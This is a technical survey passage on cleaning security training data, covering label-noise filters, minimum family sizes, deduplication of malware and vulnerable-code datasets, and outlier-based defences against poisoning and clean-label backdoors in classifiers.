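Both the rate and the structure of label errors matter. Random errors alone lowered scores by 21 to 36 points. Giving the same number of errors a realistic pattern lowered them by another 11 to 17, and the order was the same with a second classifier. Real labels were worse still, but part of that last drop reflects only how families were named. When Bai and colleagues scored only whether apps of one family ended up grouped together, the classifier trained on ClarAVy's labels got 88.1%, slightly below the 89.7% for the imitation errors. Family names don't matter for a detector that only separates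 malicious files from harmless ones, so the relevant result is the gap between random and realistic errors in the middle columns. That gap carries over only loosely, because with two classes each file has only one possible wrong label.

ClarAVy also gives a confidence score for each name, so Bai and colleagues tried deleting apps with doubtful names. Raising the minimum confidence from 0.4 to 0.7 cut the data from 4,421 apps to 1,747. Accuracy rose at every step, from 73.9% to 89.2%. Macro-F1 rose from 45.7% to 52.2% at a minimum of 0.6, then fell to 48.2% at 0.7, which the researchers attributed to the loss of rare families. The filter also changed which apps were in the test, so scores at different settings are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who tuned the filter for accuracy would have chosen 0.7, which served small families worse than 0.6.

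### Keeping the file and dropping the label

Zhang and colleagues designed a system, RoMaC, to avoid that loss. Their data held 11,455 malicious apps from 74 families, and the largest family was 119 times the size of the smallest. To create label noise, they ran 30% to 70% of the apps through an obfuscation tool, which they estimate made 20% to 50% of the labels wrong.

RoMaC first trains a network briefly and finds the 10% of apps with the highest average loss over training. It deletes these apps' labels but keeps the apps. As training continues, the network predicts a family for each of them, and RoMaC uses only predictions with a probability of at least 0.95. Even confident predictions are often wrong for small families, because the network was trained mostly on large ones. RoMaC therefore gives predictions in small families a tenth of the normal weight. It also raises the weight of correctly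 labelled apps from small families, by different amounts in six versions of the network, and averages the six outputs.

With 30% of the apps obfuscated, an ordinary network had a macro-F1 of 0.509 on the small families. Deleting suspicious labels and training on the network's own guesses, with no special treatment for small families, raised this to 0.534. Giving guesses in small families less weight and their labelled apps more weight raised it to 0.614, and the full system reached 0.672. Most of the gain therefore came from treating small families differently, and little came from the filter.

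Filtering too many labels can also do harm. With 40% of the apps obfuscated, RoMaC scored 0.648 on small families when it treated 10% of the labels as suspect, 0.574 at 30% and 0.453 at 50%. The ordinary network, which used every label as given, scored 0.486. The best setting was always between 5% and 15%, well below the estimated share of wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues explain that past a certain point, the filter catches too many correct labels along with the wrong ones. Their reference labels came from AVClass, the older version of one of the tools in the AndroTruth comparison, so they probably contain some errors.

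### Minimum family sizes

Researchers often delete rare families before any filter runs by requiring a minimum number of files per family. They usually give a practical reason, since a family of three files is too small to fill both a training set and a test set. This is still a cleaning step, and it removes families solely because they are rare.

Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, kept only the families with at least 100 files in BODMAS, a collection of 57,293 malicious Windows files from 582 families. This left 51,974 files (91%) but only 57 families (10%). The 525 removed families had about ten files each on average.

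The study aimed to improve the detection of new malware campaigns with few known samples. Because the rule had removed the small families, Rullo simulated them with large ones. For each of the 57 families, Rullo trained a neural network called MalConv on only five of the family's files, together with tens of thousands from the other families, and tested it on the family's ten newest files. MalConv detected all ten in 34 families and missed 10.5% of the new files overall. If a detector missed the same share of the 5,319 deleted files, it would miss about 560, or 1% of all the malware in BODMAS. The share missed could be higher, since a detector trained after the deletion has no examples of the deleted families. A test set filtered by the same rule would not contain the missed files.

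Several other studies also set a minimum family size. Bai and colleagues left out families with fewer than five apps, and Sun and colleagues hid only families with more than 300. Joyce and colleagues trained the malware detector for EMBER2024 on files from families of every size, but they trained a separate classifier, which identifies a file's family, only on the 2,358 families with at least ten training files. That classifier named the correct family for 68% of the test files, but its average accuracy across families, which counts small and large families equally, was 40%.

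In EMBER2024 as a whole, 2,538 of the 6,787 families have at least ten files. Requiring ten files per family would therefore delete 63% of the families but, on the published counts, at most 25,745 files, or 1.6% of the malware. That is few files compared with the BODMAS rule, but they are the atypical examples that a detector has little chance to learn elsewhere.

The closest measurement of how much deleting a family harms detection is the EMBER2024 test on families absent from the training data, where the detector's PR AUC was 0.8992. The detector still recognised a good deal of this malware, so deleting a family doesn't make it undetectable. But Joyce and colleagues counted only the 75 new families with at least ten files in the twelve weeks of the test, so the result is weak evidence about families that appear only once or twice.

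A size rule also depends on the family names. Joyce and colleagues took theirs from ClarAVy, which found no family for about 260,000 of the 1.6 million malicious files, or 16%. A team that sets a minimum size has to decide whether to keep these nameless files, and that decision affects ten times as many files as the minimum does. If the tool also labels half of a family as its better-known ancestor, the other half may fall below the minimum, and the rule will delete it as rare.

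## Deduplication

Deduplication mostly shrinks the largest groups in a malware collection, while a minimum family size removes the smallest. Deduplication draws less criticism than the other cleaning steps because a second copy of a file seems to add nothing. That is nearly true of exact copies, but many deduplication rules also merge items that are only similar, and what the dataset then loses depends on which differences the rule ignores.

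### What counts as a copy

| Level | Two items are copies if | Differences the rule ignores |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | every byte matches | none |
| Fuzzy hash | their fingerprints are close | small edits anywhere in the file |
| Feature vector | the extracted features match | anything the features leave out |
| Embedding | a neural network represents them almost identically | anything the network has not learned to tell apart |

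A file hash such as MD5 is a short code computed from all of a file's bytes. Changing one byte changes the hash, so deduplication by hash misses copies that differ only in formatting or in a random byte added by an attacker. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for copies in datasets of program functions with known security flaws. The builders of one dataset, DiverseVul, had already dropped functions with matching MD5 hashes, but 3.3% of its test items still had copies in the training data, mainly because the same code with different spacing gets a different hash. In two datasets without deduplication, the figures were 12.7% and 18.9%.

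Treating apps with matching feature vectors as duplicates is a natural choice for training a detector, as long as the features are the ones the detector uses. The detector can't distinguish two apps with the same features, so dropping one loses only the fact that there were two. A rule that compares only the functions apps call will merge two apps that call the same functions but request different permissions, and a detector that uses permissions then loses a real variant.

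An embedding is the list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent an item. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The network's training determines which differences between items affect the similarity, so a cut-off for duplicates that works for one network may be far too loose for another.

### EMBER2024's weekly rule

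EMBER2024 drops any file within a TLSH distance of 30 from one already chosen that week. TLSH is a fuzzy hash from the security company Trend Micro. Joyce and colleagues picked 30 because an earlier evaluation had found that this threshold wrongly links files only 0.00181% of the time, or about 18 times in a million.

That rate is very low for one comparison, but the procedure makes many. A week holds 50,500 files, so the last one drawn must pass 50,499 comparisons. If the published rate held for this collection, that file would match 0.9 unrelated files on average. The share of files lost is probably lower than this figure suggests, since false matches are likely to cluster among programs built with the same installer or toolkit, which include many harmless ones. The weekly quota hides this loss, as it does for the disputed files.

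The result also depends on the order in which the procedure draws files. Suppose file B is 25 units from both A and C, which are 45 units apart. If the procedure draws B first, it drops A and C. If it draws A first, it drops B and keeps A and C.

Comparing files only within the same week gives more weight to malware released over many weeks than to malware released all at once. An attacker who releases 10,000 near-identical files in a single week ends up with one file in the dataset, while an attacker who releases one a week for the whole collection period can end up with 64. The training set covers the first 52 weeks and the test set the last 12, so the second attacker also has near-copies in both sets.

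### Training on fewer copies

Molina-Coronado and colleagues measured how deduplication affects eight Android detectors. They used an algorithm from Surendran's *On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware Datasets* (2021). It picks an app at random, drops every other app within a chosen distance of it, and repeats. Surendran grouped apps by sequences of low-level instructions. Molina-Coronado and colleagues instead counted how often each app calls each Android function and set the distance to zero, so only apps with identical counts were treated as duplicates.

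After deduplication, 2,588 of the 4,800 malicious apps from 2012 to 2015 remained, as did 4,291 of the 4,800 harmless apps. The published counts imply that 2,285 of the 2,588 malware groups contained a single app. About 2% of the groups, or around fifty, had more than ten copies each and seem to have held around 30% of all the malware.

The size of a group matters because training usually minimizes an average. If group k has n(k) of the N malicious apps and the detector's average loss on it is L(k), the malware's part of the total is

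average loss = Σ [n(k)/N] × L(k).

Before deduplication, a group of 28 copies has a weight of 28/4,800, or 0.58%, and a unique app has a weight of 1/4,800, or 0.02%, so the detector gains 28 times as much from classifying the group correctly. After deduplication, both have a weight of 1/2,588, or 0.04%. Molina-Coronado and colleagues argue that without deduplication, a learner tends to neglect uncommon malware because it contributes so little to accuracy.

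They tested this by training each detector on the full data and then on deduplicated data, with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps each time. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between predictions and labels beyond chance (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The first two columns of scores use the same full test set.

| Detector | Reduces its features first? | Full training data | Deduplicated training data | Training and test data both deduplicated |
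|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicBlocks | yes | 0.726 | 0.849 | 0.814 |
| DroidDetector | yes | 0.137 | 0.250 | 0.332 |
| HMMDetector | yes | 0.263 | 0.307 | 0.229 |
| ICCDetector | yes | 0.706 | 0.747 | 0.726 |
| DroidDet | yes | 0.848 | 0.876 | 0.853 |
| MaMaDroid | no | 0.845 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| Drebin | no | 0.910 | 0.901 | 0.868 |
| AndroDialysis | no | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.551 |

Six of the eight detectors improved even though they were trained on fewer apps. BasicBlocks, which looks at short blocks of code, caught 89.3% of the malware, up from 82.3%, and its false positive rate fell from 9.7% to 4.4%.

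All five detectors that condense their features before training improved by at least 0.028, while the other three changed by between −0.018 and +0.023. This could be because copies also influence feature selection. A method that ranks features by how well they separate malware from harmless apps will favour the features of a group with 28 members, and may leave out the features that would reveal a rare trojan. Eight detectors are too few to establish this, and Molina-Coronado and colleagues did not test it.

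After deduplication, Drebin's true positive rate fell from 0.953 to 0.933, and its false positive rate fell from 0.043 to 0.031. On the balanced test set, that is about 29 more missed malicious apps and 17 fewer false alarms. In a stream of 10,000 apps with 10% malware, it would be 20 more misses and 108 fewer false alarms, which many teams would accept. Part of the change may be a shift in the detector's decision threshold, since the study compared the two versions at one operating point each. Drebin also uses permissions, text strings and other features that the deduplication ignored, so the step may have deleted variants that Drebin could tell apart.

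Deduplicating the test set lowered the scores of six detectors because they did well on the large groups of duplicates, and each group now counted only once. Discarding disputed files from a test set raises scores. Cleaning the training and test sets at the same time mixes the effects of the two changes. In the table, Drebin's kappa falls from 0.910 to 0.868, but only 0.009 of that 0.042 drop comes from the training data.

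Molina-Coronado and colleagues did not include a control that deleted the same number of apps at random. They had raised a similar objection to Surendran's work, since a smaller dataset can lower scores by itself. The objection is weaker for their own result because random deletion would probably not have improved six detectors. A more serious limit is that they split the data at random, so an app in the full test set could have a copy in the training set.

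### Test apps that match training apps

Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) studied that problem directly in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*. They first re-ran a published study of a detector updated every month with newly labelled apps. They counted a test app as leaked if its features were identical to those of any app in the training data at that point. In one collection, 10% to 40% of the test apps were leaked, depending on the month and the number of apps labelled, and in another, 10% to 30% were. The original researchers had split the data correctly, with all the training apps older than the test apps, but new Android apps often look like old ones.

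Liu and colleagues then removed the leaked apps from the test data and scored the same detectors again. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless apps that the detector lets through, because F1 is sensitive to the ratio of malware to harmless apps, which changes when apps are removed. In the second collection, with 50 newly labelled apps a month, the updated detector's balanced accuracy fell from 84.8% to 71.9%. It missed 30% of the malware in the full test and 56% of the malware left after the removal. Its lead over the best older method shrank from 15.9 points of F1 to 2.6.

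In their second case, the order reversed. From their own research, Liu and colleagues had a comparison between a random forest that used 2,970 features and a graph neural network, which reads a map of the paths an app's code can take. They had 96,000 Google Play apps from 2018 to 2021, 6% of them malicious, and tested both models in eight successive time windows. The network doesn't take a feature list as input, so they also counted a test app as leaked if its embedding was almost identical to a training app's. They set the cut-off separately for each window, always very close to 1 (0.9998, for example). More than half the test apps were often leaked. Averaged over the eight windows, the results were:

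| Model | Test apps | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | all | 14.1% | 0.7% | 92.6% |
| Graph network | all | 18.0% | 2.1% | 89.9% |
| Random forest | without leaked apps | 64.2% | 0.2% | 67.8% |
| Graph network | without leaked apps | 45.1% | 0.8% | 77.1% |

On the full test, the random forest had higher balanced accuracy than the network in all eight windows. With the leaked apps removed, the network was higher in seven of the eight. In the first window, the published rates imply that 388 of the 480 malicious test apps were leaked and 92 were not. The random forest missed 9 of the leaked apps and 67 of the others, while the network missed 44 and 37. The random forest led on the full test because it was better at detecting leaked apps, which made up most of the malicious ones.

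The full test could be defended as realistic because a detector in use has to judge every app. Liu and colleagues reply that antivirus signatures already catch known malware efficiently, so a learned model is useful for the rest. To test this, they built a combined detector that labels an app by majority vote of the training apps it matches and passes apps with no match to the model. With the graph network as its model, the combined detector did better on the full test than the random forest did, either alone or in the same arrangement. The argument depends on having a reliable signature system alongside the model, and a team without one may be better off with the random forest.

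Child-safety systems divide the work this way. Platforms find known images of child sexual abuse by hash matching, which compares uploads with fingerprints of verified material, and use classifiers to estimate whether new images are abusive. A test image that nearly copies a training image therefore tests the classifier on a job that hash matching already does. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for such a classifier on 16 November, with a separate section on deduplication.

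Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that other makers of these classifiers do not publish model cards. They also point to the card's breakdown by racial group, in which the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. The gap could have many causes, which they expect OpenAI to investigate. A breakdown like this would also help to expose a deduplication rule that merged images of one group too readily, which an average would hide.

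### Near-copies with opposite labels

Deduplication does the most direct damage to hard cases when two items are almost identical but have different correct labels. This line of C code has a flaw:

`char buf[64]; if (n <= 64) { memcpy(buf, src, n); buf[n] = 0; }`

The code copies n bytes into a 64-byte buffer and writes a zero after them. If n is 64, the zero lands one byte past the end, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Changing `<=` to `<` fixes the bug. The two versions share 29 of their 30 tokens, counting each name, number and symbol as one token.

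Messages can differ just as little. "How do I log in to my ex's email account after she changed the password?" is a request for help breaking into someone's account. If "own" replaces "ex's", it is an ordinary question about recovering one's own account, and 14 of the 15 words are unchanged. Here is what a rule based on shared units would do with these two invented pairs:

| Pair | Units shared | Cut-off 98% | Cut-off 95% | Cut-off 90% |
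|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code and its fix | 97% | keeps both | keeps one | keeps one |
| Harmful question and its harmless twin | 93% | keeps both | keeps both | keeps one |

The rule keeps whichever item came first. If that is the flawed code, the detector trains on only a vulnerable example of this pattern and will probably flag the fixed version too. If it is the fix, the detector will probably miss the flaw in the original. Either way, the data no longer contains the pair the detector needs to learn which character matters.

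Ding and colleagues' PrimeVul dataset contains many such pairs, each made of a vulnerable function and its patched version. According to *Learning to Focus* (2025), the two functions in a pair share at least 80% of their code. In *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, Farhad and Dass (2026) compared the paired functions' embeddings from CodeBERT, a language model for code, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9988 and a median of 0.9998. Given that average, at most 2.4% of the pairs could have a similarity below 0.95, so a rule that merged functions above 0.95 would merge nearly every pair. Even a cut-off of 0.9998 would merge about half.

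Ding and colleagues avoided this by treating two functions as copies only if their text was identical after normalizing the formatting. This left no copies shared between PrimeVul's training and test data, and it kept the pairs. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses a version of PrimeVul with 5,480 pairs covering 88 types of weakness. Heavier normalization would have risked losing some pairs. For example, replacing every number with a placeholder would merge a function with its fix whenever the fix only changed a buffer size.

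The pairs are also useful in tests. A detector that reacts to how risky code generally looks will flag both versions or neither, and an ordinary accuracy figure may not show this. Ding and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4, now several generations old, did no better than guessing on PrimeVul's pairs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the same pairs to study how newer language models handle warnings from code-analysis tools, because a model that reasons about the code should flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one.

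Models have much lower overall scores on PrimeVul than on earlier datasets. The language model StarCoder2 had an F1 score of 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. Duplicates can explain only part of that difference, since PrimeVul also has more accurate labels and splits its data by date.

According to Joyce and colleagues, the EMBER2024 deduplication rule compares each new file with every file already chosen that week, regardless of label. If an attacker adds a small malicious part to a legitimate program, and the two files appear in the same week within 30 units of each other, only one of them can enter the dataset.

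Merging near-copies only when their labels agree would keep pairs with opposite labels, but some of those pairs may be labelling mistakes. BigVul's builders labelled every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, and fixes often touch innocent code nearby. Ding and colleagues cite a manual check in which only 25% of the functions with that label were vulnerable. They also checked 50 functions from each of the two methods they used to label PrimeVul, and found that 86% and 92% of the labels were correct. A near-identical pair with opposite labels is therefore probably a labelling error in BigVul and probably a real hard case in PrimeVul. BigVul also contains identical functions with opposite labels, which no detector can learn to tell apart.

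The "harmless" label in a pair can be wrong too. Farhad and Dass ran code-analysis tools on the patched functions that stayed closest to their vulnerable versions and found remaining problems, such as unsafe memory allocation, in about 61% of those pairs. These tools raise false alarms, though, and attackers can't always exploit the problems that remain.

### Losing count

Deduplication discards the number of copies, even when it merges only true copies. Suppose 1,000 attackers send 10,000 malicious files. One sends 9,001 near-identical files, and the others send one each. Detector A misses only those 9,001 files, and detector B catches them and 499 of the others.

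| | Caught among all 10,000 files | Caught after deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10% | 99.9% |
| Detector B | 95% | 50% |

Teams that already block the large campaign with a signature should choose A, and other teams should choose B. This tradeoff isn't visible from the deduplicated test alone.

The raw counts are also an imperfect guide. Files reach VirusTotal because someone uploads them, so the number of copies there may differ from the number of infected computers. EMBER2024 then samples by quota, taking 15,000 malicious and 15,000 harmless 32-bit Windows programs a week but only 250 of each for Linux. Those quotas reflect how many files of each type were available, so they don't measure how common malware is on either system.

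The best-known revision of this kind in security, from 2009, was to KDD'99, a collection of network connections labelled as normal or as attacks. Researchers had used it to test intrusion detectors since a 1999 competition. Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues found that about 78% of its training records and 75% of its test records were copies. Most of the copies came from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with near-identical requests. Removing the copies cut the share of attacks in the training records from about 80% to about 24%. It also removed a real property of the traffic, because a flood attack works by repetition.

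Tavallaee and colleagues went further when they built the replacement, NSL-KDD. They ran 21 trained classifiers over the data and sampled the remaining records to include fewer of those that most classifiers got right. One version of the test set leaves out every record that all 21 got right. This version is useful for comparing detectors, because easy records no longer hide the differences between them, but a detector's score on it doesn't show what share of attacks it would catch on a network.

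Copies also provide evidence about labels. If a dataset has five copies of a file, four labelled malicious and one harmless, a majority vote would probably give the correct label, while keeping one copy at random has a 20% chance of keeping the wrong one. Thinning also affects small families. When a family of five near-identical trojans is reduced to one, the remaining file has no neighbours with the same label, so a noise filter run afterwards is more likely to delete it.

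## Removing outliers to defend against poisoned data

Sanitization is meant to remove bad data that somebody may have planted, while the other three cleaning steps deal with bad data that arises by accident. Data poisoning means adding or altering training items so that the model makes errors the attacker wants. The attacker may want to lower accuracy in general, get one particular item misclassified, or create a backdoor, which is a pattern that makes the model misclassify any item carrying it.

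Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files to train malware detectors, and often get them from platforms to which anyone can submit, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Antivirus engines label the files, so attackers can't choose the labels, but they can still create a backdoor by choosing what to submit. If an attacker submits harmless programs that share a hidden mark, the engines correctly label them harmless, and the detector may learn to treat the mark as a sign that a file is harmless. These "clean-label" attacks leave no wrong labels for a noise filter to find. Spam and abuse detectors that learn from user reports are more exposed in one respect, because whoever files a report also supplies the label.

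### What counts as suspicious

The usual defence rests on a simple argument: planted data that resembles the rest will hardly change the model, so planted data that works should look different. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe five ways to score an item with features x and label y, where μ(y) is the average of all items with that label:

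| Rule | Suspicion score |
|---|---|
| Distance from the class centre | ‖x − μ(y)‖ |
| Distance along the line between the two centres | \|(μ(malicious) − μ(harmless)) · (x − μ(y))\| |
| Distance from neighbours | distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour |
| Unusual direction | size of the part of x that lies outside the data's main directions of variation |
| High loss | loss on (x, y) of a preliminary model trained on all the data |

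The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples in each class (5% in the experiments) and trains on the rest. The loss rule flags legitimate hard examples along with poisoned ones, for the same reason loss-based noise filters do. The distance rules have a similar problem.

Suppose a detector uses two features, the number of suspicious functions a file visibly calls and the amount of scrambled code in it. The training set has 1,000 correctly labelled malicious files. Of these, 960 lie within 2 units of the point (10, 2), with many suspicious calls and little scrambling. The other 40 belong to a rare family that scrambles its code to hide its calls, and they sit close together at (2, 8). The class centre is

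0.96 × (10, 2) + 0.04 × (2, 8) = (9.68, 2.24).

Ordinary malicious files are at most 2.4 units from this centre, and the rare family is about 9.6 units away. A rule that deletes the farthest 5% (50 files) removes the entire family and ten ordinary files, although no attacker planted any of them. If harmless programs cluster around (2, 2), every remaining file with few suspicious calls is harmless, and the detector will probably miss the family.

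The second rule in the table also deletes the family, because the family lies about 7.5 units from the malicious centre, toward the harmless one. In effect, that rule removes malware that resembles harmless programs. The neighbour rule keeps all 40 files, since each has 39 close relatives. It would probably delete a family of five, because each file would have only four relatives and its fifth-nearest neighbour would be an unrelated program.

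### Planted data that looks ordinary

Losing the rare family might be acceptable if the rule also removed the attacker's data. Koh and colleagues tested whether the five rules do this, using an attacker who could add 3% to the training data and knew the original data, the test data and how the defender would train. The defender applied one of the rules and then trained a linear classifier. The researchers judged each attack by its result against whichever rule defended best.

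| Dataset | Test error, no attack | Test error, attack and sanitization |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews (positive or negative) | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | barely changed |

The rules failed on text because each one removes items that are unlike the others. Planted items can resemble each other, so each has close neighbours, and can also stay within the permitted distance of the class centre.

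The Enron training set had 4,137 messages, so the attacker added about 124 and the defender deleted about 213. Even if the rule caught every planted message, at least 89 of the deleted messages were honest. Nearly all the deleted messages were probably honest, since the attack was built to get past the rules. Koh and colleagues also note that an attacker could place data so that the defender throws out particularly good examples, though they did not test this.

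The experiment gave the attacker more advantages than most real attackers would have. It also let the attacker choose labels, which is more realistic for user reports than for files labelled by antivirus engines. When the defender's training differed from what the attacker expected, the loss rule greatly reduced the damage. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the rules. They call the class-centre rule essential because, without some limit on distance, an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. Simple sanitization therefore does stop attackers who haven't planned for it.

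Clean-label attacks on malware detectors are also hard to filter out. Severi and colleagues found that legitimate software is so varied that planted programs can blend in with it. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) describes a later defence that reduced the success of such attacks on security classifiers while keeping false positives low, without needing a separate set of clean data.

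### Voting across slices of time

An older method uses time instead of distance. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, worked on anomaly detectors for network traffic, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag everything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns that the attack is normal. Cretu and colleagues assumed that any given attack appears only briefly, so they cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. Every model then voted on each packet in a further 100 hours of traffic:

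score(P) = Σ wᵢLᵢ(P) / Σ wᵢ,

where Lᵢ(P) is 1 if model i finds packet P abnormal and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the model's weight, such as the number of packets it trained on. They deleted packets that scored above a threshold, mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, and trained the final detector on the rest. The table shows the results for two detectors on three servers.

| Detector, server | Attacks caught without cleaning | Attacks caught with cleaning | Harmless packets flagged without | Harmless packets flagged with |
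|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 77% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64% | 87% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

This is strong evidence for cleaning, since Anagram was useless without it. But false alarms rose in five of the six cases. On the www server, with about 656,000 test packets, cleaning let Anagram catch 70 attack packets but raised its false alarms from roughly 66 to 2,230. Part of the increase comes from a deliberate choice to treat rare harmless traffic, such as the random part of a cookie, as abnormal and remove it. Cretu and colleagues argue that such data contains no useful information about the site.

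The same argument would be dangerous for a malware detector. A team might train one model on each of 52 weeks of malicious files and have the models vote on which files are abnormal. If a new family appeared in only three of those weeks, the other 49 models might classify it as abnormal. It would then score 0.94, far above the threshold, even though new families are among those the detector most needs to learn.

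The method also depends on attacks being brief. When Cretu and colleagues put one attack into every slice, the final detector caught only 29% to 38% of the attack packets. They proposed that sites share models of the traffic each had found abnormal, which restored detection to 100% when one site was poisoned and two others were clean. The quicker version of this exchange more than doubled false alarms on two of the three servers and nearly doubled them on the third, because traffic that is normal at one site can be abnormal at another. Cretu and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile site could exploit the exchange to make others delete legitimate data.

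### Comparing with verified examples

Koh and colleagues left open whether a small trusted dataset could stop attackers without rejecting clean items that differ from it. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) partly answer this question for photographs in *SAGE*. They argue that a defender who has only clean examples must treat every departure from them as suspicious, but that a few confirmed poisons help identify which departures indicate poisoning. By default, SAGE uses 22 verified CIFAR-10 images, with two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons.

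The researchers first train a network on a different set of photographs so that similar images get similar embeddings. For each unverified image i, SAGE then computes

g(i) = Σ exp(τ·sim(i, j))·g(j) / Σ exp(τ·sim(i, j)),

summing over the verified images j. Here sim is cosine similarity, g(j) is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ is a number learned in training that sets how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE deletes the image if g(i) is at least 0.5. With τ at 10, for example, an image with a similarity of 0.5 to all 20 clean images and 0.9 to both poisons gets 0.85 and is deleted. If its similarity to the poisons is 0.7, it gets 0.42 and stays.

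In nine tests, each with 500 poisons among 50,000 images, SAGE found at least 480 poisons on average and deleted between 769 and 995 images in total. Between 35% and 51% of the deleted images were clean. One of these tests used a clean-label attack designed to get a single chosen image misclassified:

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Images deleted | Poisons among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 | – |
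| SAGE | 5% | 897 | 480 |
| EPIC | 5% | 20,174 | 60 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 225 | 39 |
| Meta-Sift | 40% | 1,000 | 51 |

Deep k-NN deletes images whose labels differ from those of most of their neighbours, and Meta-Sift deletes the 1,000 images it ranks as least likely to be clean. EPIC, from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), drops images that become isolated from the others during training. It stopped the attack as often as SAGE did but deleted 40% of the data. Deleting that many images at random would have removed about 200 poisoned images, more than three times as many as EPIC removed. So an attack's failure doesn't show that the defence found the poisoned images.

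Han and colleagues say that a defence should make the attack fail, keep accuracy close to that of a model trained on clean data, and discard little, and that these goals conflict. They also found that false removals depended on how the verified set was chosen. SAGE deleted about 180 to 220 clean images when the set's clean images covered all the classes evenly, but 1,500 to 2,200 when the same kind of set was drawn at random, even where it found fewer poisons. That balance would be hard to achieve with malware labels, because a verified set balanced between "malicious" and "harmless" could still contain nothing from thousands of small families. SAGE might delete files from those families if they looked more like the confirmed poisons than like anything verified as clean.

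Han and colleagues report how many clean images SAGE deleted but not how rare or difficult those images were. SAGE was also less effective against backdoors, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time, down from about 90%. They tested only images, and they did not test attackers who adapt to SAGE or a verified set containing mistakes. Such mistakes are a real possibility, because in a study they cite, professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons of this subtle type.

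### Evasive malware with the wrong label

Attackers can also poison training data unintentionally. An attacker alters a malicious file to get past a detector, someone collects the file for training, and a fooled detector labels it harmless. Košťál and Jureček (2026) simulated this in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. They used automatic tools to alter tens of thousands of malicious Windows programs, then added some of the altered files to a detector's training data, varying the share labelled harmless.

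Without any altered files in training, 26.1% of the altered test files evaded the detector. When mislabelled altered files made up 0.5% of the training data, 92.8% did. The F1 score on the ordinary test set was 0.9960 in both cases, so a team checking only that score would have missed the increase in evasion. Adding correctly labelled altered files generally lowered evasion below 26.1%. Evasion still fell when a tenth of the added files were mislabelled, but when a fifth or more were, it rose at every quantity of added files tested.

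Košťál and Jureček caution that this dataset has little variety. The detector trained on it found only 27.5% of the malware in their second, more diverse dataset. A detector trained on the second dataset had a much higher initial evasion rate, 72.9%, and it took somewhat more wrong labels to raise that rate.

They did not test sanitization, but their results suggest a limit on what it could achieve. A perfect rule that deleted every altered file would bring evasion back to 26.1%, while correcting the labels would bring it lower. A real distance rule could increase evasion, as small-loss selection can when malware uses a new disguise. If the altered files resemble harmless programs, the rule would tend to keep the ones mislabelled as harmless and delete the ones correctly labelled as malicious.

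### When the loss is worth accepting

A team whose training data comes from an open channel may still do better with sanitization. The choice depends on four quantities: the chance q that someone poisons the data, the harm H if the attack works, the share r of that harm that the rule prevents, and the cost C of the honest items it deletes. Sanitization pays if

q × r × H > C.

For example, a backdoor might let through a campaign that makes up 10% of all malware, while the deletions make the detector miss another 0.5%. If the rule prevents 70% of the backdoor's harm, sanitization is worth it when the chance of poisoning is above about 7%. If the attacker knows the rule and it prevents only 10%, the chance has to be above 50%. A company that trains on anonymous submissions might reasonably assume a chance above 7%, but one that trains only on files from its own investigations probably shouldn't.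 The harm from the deletions can also grow after deployment, as attackers discover which rare families now get through.

A team can measure C by training the detector with sanitization, without it, and with the same number of files deleted at random. It should compare how often each version misses rare and evasive malware and flags unusual harmless programs, at the same overall false positive rate. To estimate r, it can plant known poisons in a copy of the training data and record how many the rule finds and whether the attack still works. Someone who knows the rule should design some of those tests, since Koh and colleagues' results show how much that knowledge matters. Checking a sample of deleted files by hand would show how many were unpoisoned, but it won't give a reliable value for q, because well-made poisons look ordinary to inspectors too. The team can instead calculate how high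 q would have to be for sanitization to be worthwhile, and judge whether its data source is that exposed to poisoning.

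## Texts on which human moderators disagree

A later scan or closer analysis can usually settle whether a disputed file is malware, but two people can both understand a message and still disagree over whether it is offensive. Builders of moderation datasets, which are collections of posts labelled for abuse or hate, therefore ask several people to vote on each text, then reduce the votes to one label or delete the text.

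### From several votes to one label

Most builders take the majority label. When an even number of voters tie, some builders choose the more serious label. *MexHat* (2026), a dataset of Mexican Spanish videos, has two votes per video. When the two differed, its builders ranked hate speech above offensive content and offensive content above harmless content, so that every class would have enough examples. Choosing the more serious label is like calling an app malware because one antivirus engine flagged it.

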